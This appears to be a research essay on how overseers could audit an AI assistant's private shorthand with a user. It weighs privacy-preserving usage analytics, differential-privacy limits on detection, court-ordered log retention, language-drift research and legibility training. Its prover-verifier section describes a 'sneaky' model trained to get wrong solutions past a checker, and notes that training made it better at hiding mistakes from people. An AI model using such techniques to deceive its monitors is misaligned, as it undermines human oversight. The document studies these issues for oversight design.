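*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few authorised members of Anthropic's safety team can read conversations flagged for breaking the company's rules. Some abuse shows up only across many conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the team investigated the accounts, found that they were working together, and removed them. Harmful shorthand could also look innocent in any one conversation, but the pattern would appear across one user's conversations rather than across many accounts.

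Users may not expect anyone to read even one conversation. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Users would have a stronger objection if reviewers could also read their earlier conversations.

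### Summaries of many people's conversations

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets staff study how people use Claude without reading the conversations. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. A program groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

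Clio would probably put Dana's May request in a large group about payment reminders, counting her conversation but losing the word "gentle". If the summary did keep "the Tuesday thing" and the program put it in a group of its own, Clio would remove that group for having too few accounts, even if Dana's account had used the phrase 500 times. Clio also summarizes each conversation separately, so nothing would connect the May request to the March exchange.

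Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the model can misread slang and context-dependent phrases, and that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and can trace results back to accounts. One person's shorthand could then appear in the results, but the model would still have summarized the May request without access to the March exchange.

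Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, which Claude answered for every conversation, and they saw only the resulting categories and how common each was.

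A similar study could ask whether each conversation contains an unexplained phrase. This might give the first estimate of how common private shorthand is, without revealing anyone's phrases. The question would need careful wording, because Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation, even when it has little evidence. If researchers asked which private term each user had invented, Claude might report terms for users who had invented none. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The pilot also left out business customers, who may use a lot of work shorthand.

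Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They couldn't, but they linked one group to a popular open-source tool because the group's description repeated some of the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic now plans to require many more users per group and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such wording. These changes should protect users better, but they would remove the kind of wording that someone looking for shorthand needs.

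In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and showed that an attacker who planted conversations could sometimes learn one person's illness from the summaries. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but extremely difficult in practice. Annamalai and colleagues reply that only formal guarantees would be enough protection.

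### The most that a private summary can reveal

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides such a guarantee. The system resembles Clio, but it writes each group's summary from a fixed list of about 200 keywords instead of from the conversations. Each conversation can contribute at most five keywords, and the system adds random noise to the counts. A phrase that only Dana uses would have almost no chance of getting onto the list.

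The guarantee is called *differential privacy*. It limits how much a program's output can depend on any one record. Let M be the program, let x and x′ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let E be any set of possible outputs. Then

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. Liu and colleagues treat one conversation as a record. In *user-level* differential privacy, the two data sets being compared can differ in everything one user wrote.

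Suppose an overseer wants to use the program's output to find out whether Dana's history contains a harmful convention. Let x be the data if it does and x′ the same data if it doesn't, and let E contain all the outputs that would raise an alarm. The probability on the left is then the test's detection rate, and the one on the right is its false-alarm rate. If δ is 0,

detection rate ≤ e^ε · false-alarm rate

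With ε = 1 and 5% false alarms, the detection rate is at most 2.718 × 5%, about 13.6%. A test that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would have a detection rate of 5%. The limit holds for every possible E, so a better test or a more capable model can't exceed it using the same output. If one user in 1,000 had a harmful convention, an alarm about Dana would raise the probability that she was that user to at most about 2.7 in 1,000.

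Google has used Urania on real conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations about creating and editing images. All their statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04, but that figure protects a single conversation. For a convention that appears in k of a user's conversations, the limit on detection rises to e^(0.04k) times the false-alarm rate:

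| Conversations with the convention | Highest possible detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 7.5% |
| 25 | 13.6% |
| 52 | 40% |

The last row represents a phrase Dana uses in a new conversation every week for a year. The real detection rate would probably be much closer to 5%, because the researchers designed their statistics to describe general use, not to find one person's phrases. They also excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. Dana's 52 conversations could in principle meet that minimum on their own, but they would fail one based on the number of accounts.

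These limits still allow a tool to find vocabulary that many users share. It could report that thousands of users write about spirals and "the Flame", because the result would hardly change if any one of them were left out. But it is the wrong tool for finding a vocabulary that belongs to a single user.

### Logs kept for a court case

An overseer with permission to read the original conversations can do so only if they still exist. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that when users delete a chat, the company normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. If Dana had deleted the March exchange in April, it would have been gone by the end of May.

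A copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers interrupted these deletions. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order. He accepted that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

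The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep new logs from accounts linked to a list of websites. Some chats that people deleted that summer may therefore still exist. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open them, and only to meet legal obligations, so someone investigating an assistant's mistake couldn't use them.

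The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had failed to explain why a protective order, which restricts what the publishers may do with the logs, wouldn't protect users. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's offer to produce only the relevant conversations. Stein upheld Wang's order in early January 2026.

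Even 20 million conversations may not help much in decoding one person's shorthand. If a sample includes one conversation in 1,000, chosen at random, the chance that it includes both Dana's May request and the March exchange is one in a million. Anonymising the sample could also remove the link between the two. And if the company blacked out clients' names, a reader couldn't tell which of them "gentle" exempted.

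In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and hiding tools that could search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also say OpenAI redacted the sample of logs so heavily that it was unusable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users (24matins, 2026, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

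### Logs for regulators and employers

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or use such systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.

A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

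Dana's assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk, since it only chases invoices. But suppose a recruiter tells an assistant to "do the usual cut" on a pile of job applications. The log might show when the assistant ran and whom it rejected, but not the conversation in which the recruiter explained the usual cut. Even if the log included that conversation, a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted a January record by August.

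Employers can often see more than regulators. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise decide how long to keep their organisation's conversations, so an employer could keep a year's history and have someone who knows the work read it. Shorthand may be easiest to decode in this setting, though employees might then avoid writing anything they wouldn't want a manager to see. But OpenAI also offers some business customers a service that never stores their messages or its answers, so there is no history to read unless the customer keeps its own copy.

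### Assistants whose provider can't read the messages

*Whistledown* (McMurray and Tirmazi, 2025) describes a program that runs on the user's device and replaces personal details with substitutes before sending a message to the model. A provider's reviewer might then see "gentle" but not the names of the clients it applied to. McMurray and Tirmazi, whose company makes the program, call the protection "best-effort", so some details may still get through.

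A model that runs entirely on Dana's phone could keep the whole conversation there. An assistant could also encrypt its stored history with a key only Dana has. In both cases, the provider couldn't hand over the March exchange even under a court order. An overseer could still see emails that reached the clients, but would need Dana's cooperation or her device to find out why two other clients got none.

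### Where the parties disagree

OpenAI calls the publishers' demands an "overreach" that breaks with long-standing privacy norms. The judges accepted that users have a privacy interest in the logs but considered anonymisation and a protective order sufficient. The two sides were arguing about evidence for a copyright case, so we can't infer from their positions what either would think of access for a safety audit.

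Anthropic's researchers want to learn from real use because tests before release can't anticipate every problem, but they recognize that some users may find a tool like Clio invasive. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that it never analyses a specific individual's behaviour when it uses the tool for research. Annamalai and colleagues would go further and require a mathematical guarantee, and they think privacy audits should assume a more capable attacker than Anthropic does.

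Anthropic checks its releases against the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymous data. Under these guidelines, nobody should be able to single out one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or draw a specific conclusion about them. An overseer who wants to decode "gentle" has to do all three, by finding Dana's history, connecting the March exchange to the May request, and concluding what she meant. A data set that lets an overseer decode her shorthand is therefore not anonymous by this standard, so the practical question is who should have access to identifiable conversations, and when.

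### Narrower forms of access

An overseer could be required to name the action under investigation, the message that prompted it and the period to search before opening anything. They might start with any saved definition, then ask for conversations about the same clients, and open the rest only if those failed. Someone outside the investigation would approve and record each step. In Dana's case, the second step should lead to the March exchange, because that exchange began with a client's complaint. This would work well for investigating one incident, but not for screening, where the overseer has no incident to name.

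Dana could also choose what to disclose. She knows roughly when she and the assistant settled on the milder reminders, so she could find that exchange faster than a stranger could and keep the rest private. This would usually be enough for a handover to her business partner. It would work less well if she were under suspicion, because she could share the March exchange and leave out a later message that changed the meaning. The provider could confirm that an excerpt was genuine, but someone would still have to check what came after it. Her clients, whose debts the exchange mentions, would have no say unless she asked them.

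A program, rather than a person, could read the history. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a language model that works inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer whose contents are hidden from the rest of the machine. Only anonymised results, combined across users, leave it. With one user there is nothing to combine, so an audit of Dana's history would have to release something about her. The overseer might ask whether she had told the assistant to skip clients who needed more time, and get only "yes" or "no".

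Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so the system would have to limit the number of questions. The overseer would also have to think of the exception before asking about it. If the model misread the history, nobody outside could tell, though auditors could estimate how often it makes such mistakes by testing the model on histories that volunteers agreed to share. The same audit could run on Dana's device, but a smaller model might make more mistakes, and a dishonest user could alter the history first.

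All of these arrangements depend on how long the provider keeps the raw history. Suppose it deletes every conversation after 90 days. An exchange from mid-March would disappear in mid-June, even though Dana was still typing "gentle" every Tuesday in August. If the 90 days instead began when she last used the phrase, the exchange would last as long as anyone was likely to need it, and a later model could use it to relearn the phrase. But the system would have to recognize in advance which conversation explained which phrase, and if it got this wrong, it would delete the only good evidence.

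Keeping everything would avoid that mistake, but it would expose far more of what Dana and her clients had written, possibly to people she never considered. The users whose conversations went into the 20 million logs probably did not expect a newspaper's lawyers to read them. But if Dana has her history deleted quickly, she may later be unable to prove that she told the assistant to skip those two clients.

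## Ways to keep learned shorthand readable

An overseer would need to read less of Dana's history if she and the assistant had explained each phrase when they first used it. This idea goes back at least to two experiments in which people taught a computer their own commands.

### Phrases that come with definitions

In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) had 100 people play SHRDLURN, a game with coloured blocks. The player could see the target arrangement, but only the computer could move the blocks, and it started each game with no vocabulary. The player typed a command in any language, the computer listed possible results, and the player scrolled to the right one. The computer learned what the command meant from that choice.

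Most players used English, but five made up their own languages and one used Polish. Their commands often got shorter, as when "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red". One of the most successful players typed commands like "rem cy pos 1" and needed about three scrolls per command. Another 22 players never taught the computer a language. They averaged 21.6 scrolls, compared with 7.4 for everyone else.

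The computer stored what it learned as numerical weights, so it could respond correctly without interpreting a command the way the player meant it. A player who typed "pos 4" meant the fourth position. The computer had no numbered positions, but it could learn to treat "pos" as the right-hand end and "pos 1" as the left-hand end. The mismatch would stay hidden until the player asked for a position in the middle.

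Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017), in *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, replaced this guesswork with definitions. Their system, Voxelurn, builds structures from coloured cubes and starts with a small programming language. If it can't interpret a command, or the user rejects all its interpretations, it asks the user to define the command in terms it already knows. Users can then include the new phrase in later definitions. For example, "add palm tree" expands like this:

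1. "Add palm tree" means "brown trunk height 3", then "go to top of tree", then "add leaves here".
2. "Brown trunk height 3" means "add brown top 3 times", which means `repeat 3 [add brown top]`.
3. "Go to top of tree" means `select very top of has color brown`.
4. "Add leaves here" means "select all sides", then `add green`.
5. "Select all sides" means `select left or right or front or back`.

This leaves four commands in the original language: stack three brown cubes, select the top one, select the spaces on its four sides, and fill them with green. Anyone who knows that language can follow them without having met the user. The method also works for opaque phrases such as "<", which stood for "select left".

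Seventy people passed a qualifying task, and 42 of them then built whatever they liked. Over three days they made 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions. Commands that relied on these definitions made up 72.9% of all accepted commands and 85.9% of the last 10,000. The researchers paid bonuses to people whose definitions others reused, so users might write fewer definitions without bonuses.

A definition that works for the user's original example can fail on later ones, because the program has to guess which parts of a phrase can vary. Suppose someone defines "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red". If the program treated "add red left" as the part that varies, "add blue left and here" would put a blue cube on the left and a red one here. Wang and colleagues designed Voxelurn to avoid this mistake, but some definitions still generalized wrongly. Commands had 8.73 possible interpretations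 on average, so an overseer would need a record of which one the user chose.

Users couldn't redefine the original commands. Without this rule, "red" could take on many meanings, and the confusion spread uncontrollably. Dana's "gentle" would break this rule because it gives a familiar word a new meaning.

For Dana's assistant, the original language could be the set of actions its tools can perform. Her request in May might then expand to "for each client more than 14 days late who hasn't asked for more time, send the reminder without the late fee". The assistant could write those 21 words in the log while Dana kept typing her six. Getting the definition is harder. Voxelurn prompts the user for one when it can't interpret a phrase, but a language model can always interpret "gentle" somehow, so a developer would need another trigger, such as Dana correcting the assistant's first attempt.

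Definitions can help other users too. In *Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018), some participants could use commands that other people had defined for a robot. On average, they used 51 defined commands and 54 from the original language. But two of them, who apparently had little programming experience, relied almost entirely on the original commands and needed 183 and 112 of them.

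### More listeners

Developers could also train a model to use phrases that need less explanation, for example by training it with many partners. A shorthand that all of them have to understand should depend less on any one partner's habits.

Zhang, Ürker and colleagues tested this with colour words in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026). Their speaker network learned from examples of human colour naming, then played reference games with 1, 5 or 30 listener networks. The researchers measured how compact each word's range of colours was (the maximum is 1) and how far its typical colour had drifted from the human one.

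| Stage | Success | Words used | Compactness | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the games | 87% | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| After games with 1 listener | 94% | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| With 5 listeners | 93% | 23.6 | 0.28 | 42.0 |
| With 30 listeners | 92% | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.2 |

With 30 listeners, the words were almost as compact as in human usage, which scores 0.32. But the speaker used fewer words, and their meanings were further from the human ones. A compact category may be easy to learn, but an outsider who reads "green" will still expect the word to have its usual meaning.

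Total training was the same in each case, so each of the 30 listeners got only a thirtieth of it. This makes it hard to separate the effect of more listeners from the effect of less practice with each. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) notes a similar problem when researchers change the ratio of speakers to listeners.

Extra practice with rare human words helped much more. When the researchers repeated examples of rare words until each word had 200, drift after the games fell to between 27 and 29, regardless of the number of listeners.

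The listeners also kept learning during the games, so a whole group could move away from ordinary usage together. Regularly adding newcomers might prevent this. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), codes were easiest to teach when the researchers periodically reset the listener, making it learn from scratch. Codes developed with groups of two listeners were the next easiest, followed by those from groups of ten, and codes trained without resets were the hardest.

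Milli and colleagues kept the listener fixed while the speaker learned. When these speakers taught categories of animals, they always chose the kind of example a person would choose, while speakers trained jointly with their listeners did so at most 20% of the time. In a separate task with coloured shapes, people who saw the speaker's examples classified 76% of new pictures correctly, compared with 71% for people who saw random examples. The researchers didn't test people on examples from jointly trained speakers.

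A listener that never changes keeps the speaker close to ordinary usage, but it never learns what Dana means by "gentle". Training with many listeners has a milder version of the same drawback, since a word that only one of them needs is less likely to stay in use.

### Training on human language

Researchers can also teach agents a human-made language while the agents learn their task. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues did this in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with agents whose tasks included finding and catching prey on a grid. A program supplied correct descriptions of what each agent saw, such as "Prey North", and the agents learned to produce and understand them.

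These language-trained agents did better than agents with invented codes in all five tasks, with messages averaging only 1.19 words or symbols. When the researchers teamed up agents from separate training runs, the language-trained agents' success dropped only moderately. The success of agents with invented codes dropped more, even when training had pushed their messages towards numerical representations of the correct descriptions. So a loose connection to human language didn't make a code understandable to unfamiliar partners.

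The agents also responded sensibly when the researchers inserted messages by hand, usually going north more often after a message about prey in the north. But somebody had to decide in advance what each task's language could express. A language for invoices might include "late" and "fee" but have no way to say that a client had asked for more time.

Natural wording doesn't guarantee that words keep their ordinary meanings. Dana's "gentle", for example, is good English and would pass any test that checks only wording. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), agents in a translation game earned an extra reward for messages that a language model considered probable. This reduced drift somewhat but didn't preserve the meaning, so the researchers also had to constrain what the messages meant. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) measures changes in meaning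 separately, by calculating how probable a message is given the picture it describes.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copy an agent, train the copy on the task, and then train the original to imitate the copy's messages. This reduced drift and improved performance in both a simple signalling game and a translation game. Like the KL penalty, the method can help keep a model's language ordinary, but it doesn't record what one user's phrase means.

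### Rewarding messages that outsiders can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, made clarity part of the reward. They trained a large OpenAI model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could check. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The small model, called the *verifier*, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
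2. The large model, called the *prover*, practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that do the same.

Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for solution z to problem x, from 0 to 1. The ideal result has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solution z is always correct, and v(x, z) = 1.
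- **Soundness:** if any prover of the same kind offers an incorrect solution z′, then v(x, z′) = 0.

Real models can only approximate this. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The researchers were surprised that training helpful solutions to be clear to a small model also made them clearer to people. But the same training produced a model that was better at hiding its mistakes from people.

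Kirchner and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. Sullivan and Koller mention a similar trade-off at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, where a penalty for switching between languages made a model's reasoning more readable but hurt its performance.

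Kim and Lee use one model to solve a problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their version of the original game scored only 22.3%, but its prover had to write its solution without reasoning first, which may explain part of the difference. They also didn't test whether people found the translations clearer.

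A translator would let Dana keep her six words while the log held a plain version. Some people already use translators for models' own jargon. In an example from Sullivan and Koller, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge". That jargon is common across a model's users, but a translator would need the March exchange to interpret "gentle". Kim and Lee's test checks only that the final answer stays the same. Dana's translator would need a stricter test, because an incomplete definition can still lead to the right emails.

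Developers could also adapt the game to shorthand by using a verifier that has never seen the shared history. It would read the assistant's message and choose which of several actions the message described. Suppose a two-word message is clear to Dana but not to the verifier, while an eight-word version is clear to both. Vaduguru and colleagues' rule would favor the two-word message, but a rule that also required the message to be clear to the verifier would favor the eight-word version. Dana would then read six extra words every time.

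This training would apply only to what the assistant writes, since it can't change what Dana types. It would also need known correct answers, which the mathematics problems had, but only Dana can say what "gentle" was supposed to cover.

### A glossary with dates and sources

A glossary could record her answer. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phrase | "Gentle", about the Tuesday reminders |
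| Meaning | Leave out the late fee. Send nothing to clients who have asked for more time. |
| Sources | The messages of 17 March that set the rule, and Dana's message of 24 March that first called it "gentle" |
| Confirmed | By Dana, 24 March |
| Later changes | None |

When the assistant began in June to skip clients who disputed their bills, an overseer could have seen from the dates that Dana had never approved the change. The entry also links to the messages that set the rule, which a search for "gentle" might miss.

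Parts of such a glossary already exist in Ueno's design and in the memories of ChatGPT and Claude. Voxelurn is the closest working example because it stored each phrase's definition and author and tracked when other people used the phrase. No product seems to record the meaning, date and source of a user's private phrases together.

A wrong entry could be worse than none, because an overseer might trust it and stop investigating. If each of 30 entries has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole glossary is right is only 21%. Asking Dana to confirm each entry would help, but she might approve "a milder reminder with no late fee" without noticing the missing exception. Showing her a few clients and asking which of them should get a letter would be safer, but it would take up more of the time that shorthand is supposed to save.

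The glossary would also be personal data. It might spare an overseer from reading most of Dana's conversations, but it would gather her clients' troubles and her names for private appointments in one place. Its links to the original messages would stop working once the provider deleted those messages.

### A test with several readers

Researchers could test whether these methods work by giving the same shorthand to different readers. Each part of the test proposed below comes from published studies, but none of those studies has combined them.

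The researchers would ask users to mark phrases in their own logs and explain them. They would then turn each explanation into a multiple-choice question whose wrong answers include near misses. The readers would be:

- a person who sees only the message, like the naive matchers in the study by Boyce and colleagues
- a person who also has the earlier conversations in order
- a different model with the same conversations
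- the next version of the assistant, with the notes it inherits

The original assistant would answer the same questions. Another group would see the answer choices but not the message, to measure how often people guess correctly. Sullivan and Koller used a similar control when they had models guess a final answer before seeing any of the reasoning. The guessing group's accuracy would serve as "chance" in Goyal and Ray's ratio, which would now compare each reader with the original assistant.

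Suppose chance is 10% and the original assistant scores 90%. A person who scores 42% then gets a ratio of (42 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.40. With invented results, the test might give:

| Reader | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Person with only the message | 42% | 0.40 |
| Person with the history | 78% | 0.85 |
| Different model with the history | 74% | 0.80 |
| Next version with inherited notes | 58% | 0.60 |

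All the readers should also interpret some plainly worded requests from the same users. If strangers did badly on those too, part of the problem would be that they didn't know the business. Testers should also report the original assistant's accuracy, because a low score would make every ratio look better.

To test a glossary, the researchers could add a person who has the message and the glossary but none of the conversations. If that person did about as well as the one with the full history, an overseer could usually understand the shorthand without reading the conversations. The researchers should also record how long users spent writing and confirming the entries, since few people would maintain a glossary that took longer than typing the instructions in full.
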